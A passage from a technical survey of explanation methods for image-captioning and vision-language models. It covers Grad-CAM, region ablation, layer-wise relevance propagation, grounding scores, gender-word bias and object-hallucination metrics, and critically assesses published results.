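where $\overline{\nabla z}$ is the average gradient of the other words' logits, weighted by their probabilities. The factor $1 - p(w)$ is small when the model is confident. In the invented caption "a dog catches a frisbee", it is 0.6 for "catches" and 0.3 for "frisbee". A noun with a probability of 0.99 has a factor of only 0.01, so it may contribute almost nothing to the map, however clearly the object appears in the photograph.

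The remedy is to compute a map for each word. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the target can be any differentiable quantity in the network, including a word in a caption. Other researchers have since used single-word Grad-CAM maps to check which image regions gender words depend on and to provide a baseline for relevance propagation.

### Comparison with where people look

Selvaraju and colleagues did measure agreement with people in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. Their model had no attention and chose from 1,000 answers, so they could use the score of one answer, as with a classifier. The human data were maps of where people looked to answer the same questions. *Weakly Supervised Grounding for VQA in Vision-Language Transformers* (2022) describes the usual comparison. Researchers shrink the model's map and the human map to a 14 × 14 grid,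 rank the cells of each by brightness, correlate the rankings, and average the correlations over the three human maps for each question.

Over 1,374 pairs of questions and images, the rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would score zero and identical rankings would score one. Selvaraju and colleagues considered this surprisingly good for a model that had not been trained to locate relevant regions, but the agreement is weak. A map could also beat random ones just by highlighting the centre of the image, since photographers tend to put the main subject near there.

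A faithful map doesn't have to match what people expect, as with the detector that found skis by their poles. One model answered "Tennis ball" when asked "What is the person hitting?", and its map suggested that it had used the surroundings and not the ball.

### Keeping one region and removing the rest

*Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (Ramanishka, Das and colleagues, 2016) uses ablation to get a separate map for each word. The method keeps one part of the image and removes everything else, whereas most ablation methods hide one part. The captioning model turns a photograph into a grid of 64 vectors, called descriptors. One LSTM reads the descriptors row by row, and another writes the caption.

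To score region $i$ for a word, they delete every descriptor except $v_i$ and use teacher forcing to read off the probability that the word still gets:

$$q_i(w) = P(y_t = w \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, v_i)$$

They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions from one region are from a reference distribution $p$. They then take as the reference a distribution that gives the chosen word a probability of one. Every other term disappears:

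$$\text{Loss}(t,i,w) = \sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{q_i(k)} = \log\frac{1}{q_i(w)}$$

A region that on its own gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.05 has a loss of 3.00. The region with the lowest loss becomes the brightest. For a phrase such as "a small boy", Ramanishka and colleagues add up the losses of the words. The simplification removes the word's probability given the whole image from the score.

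Before drawing a map, Ramanishka and colleagues reverse the sign of the losses and rescale them to fill the range from 0 to 1. This can make a word look grounded when it is not. If every region gives "a" a probability between 0.80 and 0.82, the losses range only from 0.20 to 0.22, but the rescaled map still has a bright spot and a dark one. They warn that maps for words such as "a" and "is" can appear concentrated for this reason.

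The method needs one forward pass per region, or 64 for a photograph. The image network runs only once, because the method deletes regions after that step, and each pass gives the probabilities for every word in the caption. A video of $m$ frames with $r$ regions each takes $r \times m + m$ passes to find the important frames and regions. With 26 frames and 64 regions per frame, that is 1,690 passes, although they can run in parallel. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one partial backward pass per target, so a ten-word caption takes ten backward passes. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a later method that combines attention with gradients, also needs one backward pass per generated token.

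### How well the region maps find objects

Ramanishka and colleagues tested their maps on the human captions and boxes of Flickr30k Entities, using two measures. Attention correctness is the share of a map that falls inside the box for a phrase. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside that box, and accuracy is the share of maps that score a hit.

| Map | Attention correctness |
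|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.321 |
| Soft attention | 0.387 |
| Soft attention trained on human boxes | 0.433 |
| Caption-guided saliency | 0.473 |

The region test did better than soft attention, even when the attention was trained on boxes. But the first three figures come from Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the captioning models differ as well as the methods. (Liu and colleagues' own paper gives 0.384 for soft attention.) The captions were about equally good, with METEOR scores of 18.3 for Ramanishka and colleagues' model and 18.5 for soft attention.

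In the pointing game, the region maps scored 0.501, random points scored 0.268, and always pointing at the centre of the photograph scored 0.492. The maps were therefore barely better than a rule that ignores both the model and the phrase. They were clearly better than the centre rule for animals (0.690 against 0.599) but worse for people, clothing, instruments and body parts. The maps look stronger on attention correctness, partly because that measure's baseline spreads the weight evenly rather than favouring the centre.

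Both scores also depend on the object being in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the ordinary pointing game doesn't penalise a method for highlighting a zebra as a "bird" when the picture contains no bird. In their version, a method draws maps for a classifier's five most likely labels and can reject any label whose map is too faint. Rejecting the label of an absent object counts as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for an older method. A similar rule would be useful for captions, which often mention objects that are not there.

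Some of Ramanishka and colleagues' maps for single words do not match the surrounding phrase. For "a woman in a red and white outfit", the map for "red" was brightest on the cyclist, but the map for "white" was brightest elsewhere. In a video that the model wrongly described as "a woman is skating on the snow", the regions that best supported "skating" were patches of snow, with little on the skier. The researchers suggest that this could explain the mistake. The map shows that snow alone makes "skating" fairly likely, but not that the model ignored the skier when it had the whole video.

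### An input the model never met in training

The main difficulty with this test is that the model was never trained on regions in isolation. Its first LSTM learned to process sequences of 64 descriptors, but the test gives it only one. The resulting memory state may be unlike any that the second LSTM learned to use, so a low probability could result from the unfamiliar input or from a lack of evidence in the region. The model may also rely more on its language prior. Stretching the map hides an effect that is the same for every region, but not one that varies between regions.

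Hiding one small patch with a grey square also creates an unusual image, but it leaves most of the photograph in place, whereas keeping only one region removes 63 of the 64 descriptors. The localisation scores suggest that the one-region test still recovers some real information, at least for animals, but they do not show how much the unfamiliar input distorts that information.

Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *ReCLIP*, provide some evidence that it matters how the rest of the picture is removed. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to find the object that a phrase describes. For each candidate box, they either cropped the photograph to the box or blurred everything outside it, then chose the box whose image best matched the phrase. On one dataset, RefCOCO+, the same boxes and phrases gave 41.28% accuracy with cropping and 47.23% with blurring.

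### Small changes and sufficient regions

Grad-CAM avoids unfamiliar inputs because it computes gradients at the real photograph, but it describes only how the score would respond to small changes in the activations. The region test instead measures whether one region is enough to make a word likely.

The region test and the gradient can give very different results. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and either one is enough to give "dog" a probability of 0.95. The region test marks both dogs as important, but the gradient may be close to zero for both, since a small change to one dog makes little difference while the other is visible. For "catches", the model may need to detect both a dog and a frisbee. Neither region is then sufficient on its own, so the region test gives both a low score, but a small change to either could have a large effect. Neither result is wrong, but readers need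 to know what a heatmap measures.

Subramanian and colleagues compared the two approaches on ALBEF, a model introduced in *Align before Fuse* (2021). ALBEF scores a text against an image in two ways. The similarity score compares a vector for the whole image with one for the whole text, while the matching score comes from further layers in which the words attend to image patches. The table shows how often each method chose the right box.

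| Target score | Method | RefCOCOg | RefCOCO+ test A | RefCOCO+ test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Keep one region | 54.07% | 45.90% | 39.58% |
| Similarity | Grad-CAM | 47.53% | 44.60% | 36.00% |
| Matching | Keep one region | 55.21% | 51.82% | 42.63% |
| Matching | Grad-CAM | 55.92% | 61.75% | 42.79% |

The region test did better for the similarity score, and Grad-CAM did at least as well as the region test for the matching score. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM may suit models in which image and text interact more deeply, although it was clearly better on only one of the three test sets.

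Isolating a region also removes its relation to other objects, which is needed to match a phrase such as "the cat to the left of the dog". This loss made little difference for CLIP because the model could barely use such relations. When choosing between "left" and "right" or "front" and "behind" for simple computer-generated scenes, it was 43% to 53% accurate, about the same as guessing.

### Grad-CAM on newer vision-language models

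Most newer models use transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. *Align before Fuse* instead applied Grad-CAM to cross-attention, the attention weights between words and image patches. In the simplest version, each weight $A_{ij}$ between word $i$ and patch $j$ is multiplied by the gradient of a target score $s$:

$$C_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

This gives the attention map a target score, which it otherwise lacks. The map then excludes a patch with a large weight if changing that weight would not affect the target score. *The ART of Composition* (2024) uses this approach because raw cross-attention maps are often noisy and cover too much of the image.

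Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning*, tested whether the gradients help on BLIP, a model with one part that writes captions and another that scores how well a caption matches an image. Each part has 12 layers of cross-attention, with 12 sets of weights per layer. The researchers compared plain and gradient-weighted cross-attention in every layer of both parts, using phrases from RefCOCO+ for which people had marked the right object. The gradient-weighted map from layer 7 of the matching part was by far the most accurate.

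That map explains the matching score, not the probability that the captioning part of the model gives to a word. It can show which patches make "fish" fit the picture, but the captioning part may have written "fish" for other reasons. Li and colleagues also chose the layer by its agreement with human annotations, which favours plausible maps.

They came closer to testing the captioning part when they changed the image patches it received. In one photograph, multiplying the vectors for a pair of sunglasses by five made the model add "dark glasses" to its caption. In another, setting those vectors to zero removed "sunglasses" from the caption, which then mentioned a black shirt. These are single examples, but they show the patches directly affecting the words.

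The choice of layer is a wider problem. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one image and label in a standard vision transformer, depending on the layer, the kind of activation and the way of averaging gradients. Some maps covered the object, and others were almost the inverse. On BLIP, the maps also changed with the word and the layer, and some faded out in later layers. Of 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on such models, only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work as its basis. Unless a paper specifies and justifies its version, readers cannot reproduce a map or tell whether the researchers picked the one that looked best.

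Maps for single words can also be misleading in models that write long answers. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) shows an example in which class activation mapping, the method that Grad-CAM generalises, produced stronger activations over the image for the word "with" and for a full stop than for the objects that the answer named.

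## Layer-wise relevance propagation: separating the image from the preceding words

The maps described so far cover only the image, but a captioning model also bases each word on the words it has already written. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), devised by Bach and colleagues, passes a score back through a network layer by layer, so it can score the image and the earlier words in one calculation. Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues adapted LRP to LSTM captioning models with attention in *Understanding Image Captioning Models beyond Visualizing Attention* (2020), and extended the work in a journal article, *Explain and improve* (2022). For each word in a caption, their method gives every pixel and every earlier word a score, which is positive for evidence supporting the word and negative for evidence against it.

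### Two rules for dividing relevance

The simplest LRP rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. It breaks down when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\,\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{y_j + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(y_j)}$$

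Here $x_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, and $y_j$ is the neuron's total before its activation function. The constant $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.01 in their experiments.

Suppose a neuron has relevance 2, and its three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −4, a total of 1. The table shows each input's share of the relevance under the epsilon rule and under a rule that counts only positive contributions.

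| Input | Contribution | Epsilon rule | Positive contributions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 5.94 | 1.20 |
| Second | 2 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| Third | −4 | −7.92 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

The epsilon rule loses 0.02 of the relevance here, and it loses more when the contributions nearly cancel. If the second input had contributed 1.02, the neuron's total would be only 0.02. The simplest rule would give shares of 300, 102 and −400, and the epsilon rule would give 200, 68 and −267. The epsilon rule's shares are still very large, and they add up to 1.33 instead of 2. A small epsilon prevents division by zero, but inputs that nearly cancel can still receive large scores of opposite sign.

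Sun and colleagues use the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers of the image network and the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the decoder. The positive-only rule never reverses the sign of the relevance it passes on, so negative pixels in their maps get their sign from the layers between the convolutional layers and the word.

### From one word back to the pixels and the text

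One of the models they explain has two LSTMs. The first reads the previous word and a vector that summarises the whole image. An attention step then uses its state to compute weights $\alpha_{ti}$ over 196 grid vectors $v_i$. As in the model of Lu and colleagues, the attention step can also put weight on a visual sentinel $s_t$, a vector drawn from the decoder's memory. If $g_t$ is the sentinel's weight, the context vector is

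$$\hat{c}_t = (1-g_t)\sum_i \alpha_{ti} v_i + g_t s_t$$

The second LSTM reads this vector, and a final layer scores every word in the vocabulary. LRP explains a word by running through the model in reverse:

1. It starts with the final layer's logit for the chosen word.
2. The final layer's input is the sum of the context vector and the second LSTM's state, so the epsilon rule divides the relevance between those two.
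3. The second LSTM passes its share back to the context vector, the first LSTM's state and its own previous state.
4. The epsilon rule divides the context vector's relevance among the 196 grid vectors and the sentinel.
5. The first LSTM passes relevance to the previous word, the whole-image vector and the states from the step before.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for each earlier word, back to the start of the caption.
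7. The method adds up all the relevance that reached the image vectors at any step and passes it through the image network to the pixels.

An LSTM also contains gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the information passing through. LRP gives all the relevance to the information and none to the gate.

This procedure traces relevance through the LSTM's memory and the whole-image vector, which an attention map misses. Relevance that reaches the sentinel is also propagated backwards, and some of it can reach the image because the first LSTM takes the whole-image vector as input. Sun and colleagues first described the sentinel as text-only information and later, more accurately, as text-dominant.

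The method treats the earlier words as fixed inputs, so relevance that reaches a word stops there. Its image scores therefore measure only the image's direct effect, not its influence through earlier words. The scores are also not contrastive, because LRP starts from the logit of a single word.

### Attention weights as fixed numbers

In step 4, Sun and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, as if they were ordinary trained weights in a linear layer. For one component $d$ of the context vector, grid vector $i$ receives

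$$R(v_{i,d}) = R(\hat{c}_{t,d})\,\frac{(1-g_t)\,\alpha_{ti}\,v_{i,d}}{\hat{c}_{t,d} + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat{c}_{t,d})}$$

The numerator is what the location added, its attention weight times its value vector. Including the value vector corrects one fault of plain attention maps, which show only the weights. In the earlier example, the three patches had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third patch added nothing, the epsilon rule would give the first patch only 12% of the relevance of the output's first component and the second patch 88%.

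LRP assigns no relevance to the calculation that produced the attention weights. Suppose a model is about to write "umbrella" after "a woman holding a red", and the word "red" has affected the attention weights. Two image patches have values of 4 and 0 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 3.6. Without "red", the weights would have been 0.5 each and the output 2.0. In this sense, "red" is responsible for 44% of the output, but LRP assigns all the relevance to the first patch and none to "red" for changing the weights. "Red" can still receive relevance by other routes, such as the LSTM's memory.

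LRP can explain how the attended information supported a word, but not why the model attended there. Similarly, it cannot explain why the LSTM's gates let particular information through. An ordinary gradient includes the effect of a small change in the attention weights, which LRP leaves out, so the two methods can disagree about an earlier word even when both are computed correctly. This omission also affects how LRP divides relevance between image and text, because an earlier word that acts mainly by directing attention will look less important than it is.

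### Removing pixels and words

Sun and colleagues compared LRP with attention, Grad-CAM and several other gradient methods, including Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail to Grad-CAM's coarse patches by enlarging the map and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the result of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a gradient calculation that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input.

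One of their examples, which they call anecdotal evidence, is a photograph for which the captioning model correctly wrote "suit". LRP and Guided Grad-CAM highlighted the tie knot, collar and shoulder, while the attention weights spread over the sleeves and chest. When the researchers masked the features that LRP and Guided Grad-CAM had highlighted, the model no longer wrote "suit" and identified what remained as a jacket. When they masked the lower part of the suit instead, it still wrote "suit".

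For the journal article, the researchers ran the test on 9,645 object words. They divided each image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, masked the 20 patches that a method ranked as most relevant to a word, and had the model caption the altered image. A method did well if the word often disappeared from the new caption. They conclude that explanation methods can reveal evidence that attention does not.

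The test measures an effect on the model, but it may favour detailed maps. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for VGG-16, 20 patches cover only 2.6% of the picture. A detailed map can spread them over the edges and distinctive parts of an object. In an attention map or a Grad-CAM map, each cell of the 14 × 14 grid covers four patches, so the 20 highest-ranked patches tend to form a few blocks. Damage at many points may disrupt recognition more than the same amount in one place, even if both maps highlight the right object. The test also counts every disappearance of a word equally, even when the model has only switched from "man" to "person" and still recognises the object.

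Sun and colleagues tested the scores on earlier words in a similar way, by deleting the three words with the highest relevance. Attention over the image cannot be tested this way because it gives no scores to earlier words. The gradient methods can, because summing the gradient over the numbers that represent a word gives that word a score. Deleting three words from a short, unfinished caption can leave a fragment unlike anything in the training data, such as "a on of" from "a man riding on top of", so part of any effect may come from the broken sentence rather than the loss of those particular words.

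### Relevance inside object boxes

The other main test uses attention correctness, the share of a map that falls inside the named object's box. Sun and colleagues set negative scores to zero before calculating it and tested only object words that also appeared in the human captions. In the first version of the paper, they tested 5,786 such words that the model with two LSTMs generated for COCO photographs. Attention scored lower than every explanation method, including a simple baseline that multiplies the gradient by the input.

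| Method | Detail of the image map | Meaning of a negative score | Scores earlier words? | Rank in the first box test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pixels | None in particular | Yes | 1 |
| LRP | Pixels | Evidence against the word | Yes | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 14 × 14 grid | Negative values removed | Yes | 3 |
| Attention | 14 × 14 grid | No negative values | No | 4 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the top two methods' lead to their more detailed maps. A coarse map extends beyond the box even when it is centred on the right object, so the ranking partly depends on resolution.

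The journal article's results were less one-sided. The article covers 4,691 words from an LSTM model with adaptive attention and 4,649 from a model with multi-head attention, which uses several sets of attention weights, called heads, side by side. The detailed methods scored about as well as attention or better. For the multi-head model, however, attention's score came from whichever head did best on each word. This favours attention, because nobody can pick the best head for a new photograph without already having the box. The article also reports that multi-head attention locates objects better than the LSTM model's attention, but the best-head rule probably accounts for part of that advantage.

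Guided Grad-CAM's first place is a reason to be cautious about box scores. Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation fail the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, which check whether a heatmap changes when a network loses what it has learned. In a draft of the journal article, Sun and colleagues noted that these methods' box scores also changed less between the two captioning models than LRP's. A method that mostly traces the outlines of objects can place its heatmap scores inside the box without revealing much about the model. Sun and colleagues still consider Guided Grad-CAM useful and point to similar results on brain scans, where methods that fail those tests gave coherent explanations.

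They also used the boxes to test whether the sign of a score is meaningful. They removed the positive scores and measured how much of the total size of the negative ones lay inside the box. The share was low for LRP, so the evidence against a word lay mostly outside the object it named. The share was high for Guided Grad-CAM, which suggests that its positive and negative scores both mark relevant pixels and that the sign has no clear meaning. Sun and colleagues take this as confirmation that LRP's signs distinguish evidence for a word from evidence against it, and they later used the scores to look for invented objects and to fine-tune the models. The result is consistent with their interpretation but doesn't establish it, because the test measures only where the negative scores lie. A direct test would mask the pixels with negative scores and check whether the word becomes more probable.

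### Transformer captioners

By 2022 many captioning models were transformers. Cornia, Baraldi and Cucchiara (2022), in *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models*, studied three of them, each with two or three layers and eight heads per attention layer. No single set of attention weights showed what the model used, so they turned to attribution. They used three gradient methods rather than LRP: the plain gradient (which they call saliency), guided backpropagation and integrated gradients.

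The models came in two forms. One received regions that an object detector had found, and the other received an image cut into 49 patches. In both cases, the researchers added up the attribution scores within each detected region and noted the highest-scoring region for every word. They then compared the detector's label for that region with the nouns in the caption:

$$\text{GroundingScore}(\delta) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t \in N}\ \max_{\tau \in [t-\delta,\,t]} \operatorname{sim}(w_t, c_\tau)$$

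Here $N$ is the set of positions at which the model wrote a noun, $w_t$ is the noun at position $t$, and $c_\tau$ is the label of the top region at step $\tau$. The similarity comes from GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. With $\delta = 0$, only the region for the noun itself counts. Setting $\delta = 1$ adds the region for the preceding word, and $\delta = \infty$ adds the regions for all earlier words. In one caption, the skis were the top region one word before the model wrote "skis", and the score rose from 88.8% at $\delta = 0$ to 100% at $\delta = 1$.

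The table gives the scores on COCO's test images, in per cent. Each cell shows the score at $\delta = 0$ and then at $\delta = \infty$. SMArT and M² add learned memory vectors to the standard transformer, and M² also has extra connections between its layers.

| Model and image input | Saliency | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, regions | 75.0 / 80.8 | 67.0 / 80.6 | 79.2 / 85.8 |
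| SMArT, regions | 79.8 / 86.2 | 72.3 / 83.4 | 80.7 / 87.9 |
| M², regions | 80.2 / 86.3 | 71.3 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 85.0 |
| Standard, patches | 69.9 / 71.7 | 67.1 / 79.2 | 69.1 / 80.9 |
| M², patches | 70.0 / 71.8 | 67.5 / 80.1 | 69.9 / 81.3 |

Cornia and colleagues conclude that SMArT and M² ground their words better than the standard transformer. But with regions as input and $\delta = 0$, M² leads the standard model by 5.3 points under saliency and trails it by 4.2 under integrated gradients. Both comparisons use the same captions, so the reversal comes entirely from the attribution method.

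They also conclude that using patches encourages hallucination and poor localisation, because the scores are lower and rise less as $\delta$ grows. The scores at $\delta = 0$ are lower in nearly every comparison, but the smaller rise appears clearly only under saliency. Under integrated gradients, the scores of all three models rise more with patches than with regions (11.8 points against 6.6 for the standard transformer). The captions don't suggest more hallucination either. M² did about equally well with both inputs on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions (130.9 with patches and 131.2 with regions), and with patches its nouns covered slightly more of the objects people had named. The comparison also favours the region models, because the score uses a detector's regions and labels, and only the region models received detected regions as input.

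Looking back to earlier words makes the score harder to interpret. Cornia and colleagues read a late rise in the score as a sign that the model attended to an object early and remembered it. That reading would make sense for attention weights in an LSTM, but an attribution explains the model's score for one particular word. The skis were the top region for the word before "skis", so they were evidence for that earlier word. If the model had stored information about them and used it for "skis", the gradient for "skis" would already include the path through that stored information.

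The score needs no human captions or boxes, so Cornia and colleagues could also apply it to more than 21,000 simulated indoor images from a robot's point of view, where the results were similar or slightly better. But a score of 70% is hard to interpret, because unrelated nouns can still have some GloVe similarity and the researchers give no score for regions chosen at random.

Multimodal language models have replaced both generations of captioning model, but researchers still pick one token's score, hold the earlier text fixed and divide the credit between the image and that text. They have also developed LRP rules for transformers, where the decision to treat attention weights as constants applies to every head in every layer.

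## Hallucinated objects and guessed gender: do explanations reveal wrong captions?

A captioning model may write "woman" because the photograph shows a kitchen, or "bench" because captions often describe people sitting on benches. A faithful explanation could show that the model based such a word on the wrong part of the image or on earlier words in the caption. Researchers have tried this on wrong gender words and on hallucinated objects, which a caption names but the image does not contain.

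### Gender words and their context

In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied how captioning models choose between "man" and "woman". They used COCO photographs whose human captions mention a man or a woman but not both, so the labels record how annotators described a person's appearance. There were about three images of men for every image of a woman. Models can exaggerate the patterns in such data. Among human captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% used a male word, compared with 81% of captions from *Show and Tell*, a model fine-tuned on these images.

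To reduce this, Burns and colleagues added two terms to the training loss and called the resulting model Equalizer. The Appearance Confusion Loss uses a copy of the photograph, $I'$, in which a flat average colour covers the person. The model should then have no preference between the two words, so the loss is the difference between their probabilities, given the earlier words $w_{<t}$:

$$C = \big|\,p(\text{woman} \mid I', w_{<t}) - p(\text{man} \mid I', w_{<t})\,\big|$$

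The Confident Loss uses the original photograph $I$ and penalises the wrong gender word. For an image of a woman it is

$$F = \frac{p(\text{man} \mid I, w_{<t})}{p(\text{woman} \mid I, w_{<t}) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If "woman" has a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the loss is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if the probabilities are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93, so a model can write "person" without a penalty from this term.

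To check what the gender words depended on, the researchers drew two heatmaps for the word "man" or "woman" in the human caption. One was a Grad-CAM map, and they made the other by blanking out one cell of a 10 × 10 grid at a time and recording how far the word's log-probability fell. They scored both kinds of map with the pointing game, counting a hit when the brightest point lay on the person. The table gives the results from *Women also Snowboard* in per cent. The error rate is the share of captions with the wrong gender word, and neutral words such as "person" do not count as errors. The hits come from the balanced test set, which has 500 images of each gender.

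| Model | Error, original mix | Error, balanced set | Grad-CAM hits | Occlusion hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Show and Tell*, fine-tuned | 12.83 | 19.30 | 37.0 | 42.8 |
| Extra training weight on gender words | 13.56 | 16.30 | 39.9 | 49.8 |
| Equalizer without the Appearance Confusion Loss | 7.57 | 10.10 | 43.8 | 51.1 |
| Equalizer | 7.02 | 8.10 | 47.5 | 53.7 |
| Random point | – | – | 21.0 | 21.3 |

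Equalizer's error was lower partly because it wrote neutral words more often. With the original mix of images, the error for women fell from 34.1% to 13.0%, and the share of correct gender words rose from 46.3% to 57.4%. For men, the error hardly changed, going from 4.2% to 4.6%, but the share of correct gender words fell from 75.1% to 59.0% because more captions used neutral words.

The models with fewer errors on the balanced set generally had more hits, which supports the idea that context caused some of the errors. But this comparison between models does not show that a heatmap can identify an individual wrong caption. Equalizer's Grad-CAM maps missed the person in 52.5% of cases, but only 8.1% of its captions had the wrong gender word, so most misses came from images that it captioned without a gender error. Burns and colleagues would count some of these as correct words written for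 the wrong reason. In one photograph of a man preparing food in a kitchen, all the models they compared wrote "man", but only Equalizer's map was brightest on him. Other misses may reflect the coarse 8 × 8 grid behind the Grad-CAM maps.

A hit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the target was the score for one word, not the difference between the scores for "woman" and "man". A map for "woman" could be brightest on the person even if the model chose "woman" over "man" because of the kitchen.

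Burns and colleagues also ran a test that needs no heatmap. They covered the people in the test images and counted the gender words the models still wrote. Equalizer used male words 1.98 times as often as female words, compared with 3.45 times for the version without the Appearance Confusion Loss. Because the people were hidden, this preference must come from the surroundings or the language prior.

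### Counting hallucinated objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which researchers still use. It has one version for objects and one for sentences:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

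For example, one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a picture with no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is hallucinated, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. The measure covers the 80 kinds of object that annotators outlined in COCO, and a list of synonyms matches words such as "player" to "person". An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or if a human caption mentions it.

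On the standard COCO test images, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. The usual caption scores did not always reflect these errors. Training one model directly for a higher CIDEr score raised that score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Rohrbach and colleagues then looked for the causes by training one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict each word from the earlier words alone. In the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the fork was hallucinated. The language-only model ranked "fork" first for that position, while the image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Among five versions of one captioning model, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors consistent with the language-only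 model's predictions, and those that hallucinated less tended to make errors consistent with the image-only model's predictions.

This pattern suggests that language priors cause many hallucinations, but agreement with a language-only model doesn't prove that they caused any particular one, because such a model also predicts many correct words. The position of the errors also supports this explanation, since hallucinated objects appeared on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption, after several words that could have suggested them. The most commonly hallucinated object was a dining table, often after the word "sitting" or "top".

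Most of the reduction in these errors came from the detailed image vectors, and little came from the attention weights that published maps display. In the five-version comparison, the full model hallucinated in 10.8% of captions. Replacing attention with a plain average of the image vectors raised this to 14.2%, and removing the spatial grid of image vectors raised it to 25.7%.

### Separating correct words from hallucinated ones

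If hallucinated words come mainly from the preceding text, their image heatmaps should show less support than those of correct words. Sun and colleagues tested this on their model with adaptive attention, trained on Flickr30k. They collected 1,027 correct and 715 hallucinated uses of the 20 most frequent object words. They reduced each heatmap to a single number, such as its average, maximum or 5% quantile (the value that only 5% of the pixels fall below). They also tested the model's image-or-text gate, which is the share of weight it puts on the image instead of the visual sentinel. The table shows the best result for each signal.

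| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| LRP, 5% quantile | 0.602 |
| Image-or-text gate | 0.601 |
| Grad-CAM, 5% quantile | 0.594 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, maximum | 0.574 |
| Attention, 5% quantile | 0.560 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is here the probability that a randomly chosen correct word has a higher score than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. The test has 1,027 × 715 = 734,305 such pairs, and the best LRP statistic ranks about 442,000 of them correctly and 292,000 incorrectly.

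An AUC of 0.6 is too low for flagging hallucinated words usefully. Suppose the scores of the correct and hallucinated words follow bell curves of equal width, and a user flags every word that scores below the midpoint between the two averages. This would catch about 57% of the hallucinated words but also flag 43% of the correct ones. In Sun and colleagues' sample, that is about 410 hallucinated words and 440 correct ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged words would be correct.

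LRP's lead over the gate is also negligible. With this many words, an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.014, eight times the difference between the two methods' AUCs. The gate is a single number that the model already computes, whereas LRP needs a full backward pass for every word. The LRP figure is the best of four statistics, the worst of which scored only 0.517. Sun and colleagues say only that LRP can "weakly" recognise hallucinated words.

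Their examples suggest one reason for the poor separation. Most of the LRP maps they show for hallucinated words contain many negative pixels, as they would if the words came from the text. But when the model mistook a yellow frisbee for a banana, the frisbee had positive scores. That map may well be faithful, because the frisbee could have made "banana" more likely. An explanation of this kind of error shows strong image evidence, as it would for a correct word, so a person has to recognise the frisbee to notice the mistake.

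### Fine-tuning with relevance scores

Sun and colleagues also used LRP to change the model, in a method they call LRP-inference fine-tuning. The model first predicts a word. Unless it is a function word such as "the", LRP passes its score back through the final layer to the context vector and the decoder's hidden state. For each of these two vectors, the method turns the relevance $R$ of every number into a weight between 0 and 2:

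$$\omega = \frac{R}{\max |R|} + 1$$

Relevance scores of 4, −2 and 0 become weights of 2, 0.5 and 1. The model multiplies its features by these weights and predicts the word again, and training compares the new prediction with the human caption. The weights strengthen the features that supported the first prediction, even if it was wrong. If it was wrong, the weights usually make the wrong word more probable and increase the loss, so training should correct those features more strongly. The method also strengthens support from the hidden state, which carries information about the earlier words, so it does not directly favour the image over the text.

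Sun and colleagues measured mean average precision for the most frequent object words and compared the method with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. Precision rose in all eight Flickr30k models, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. The largest gain was from 60.7 to 65.0, in a model with adaptive attention. On COCO, precision rose by 0.4 to 2.0 points in the four models with adaptive attention. It fell slightly in three of the four models with multi-head attention (from 78.1 to 77.7 in one) and rose by 0.1 in the other. They suggest that the COCO models had less bias to remove, because that dataset is larger and its vocabulary more balanced, and that multi-head attention already locates objects better.

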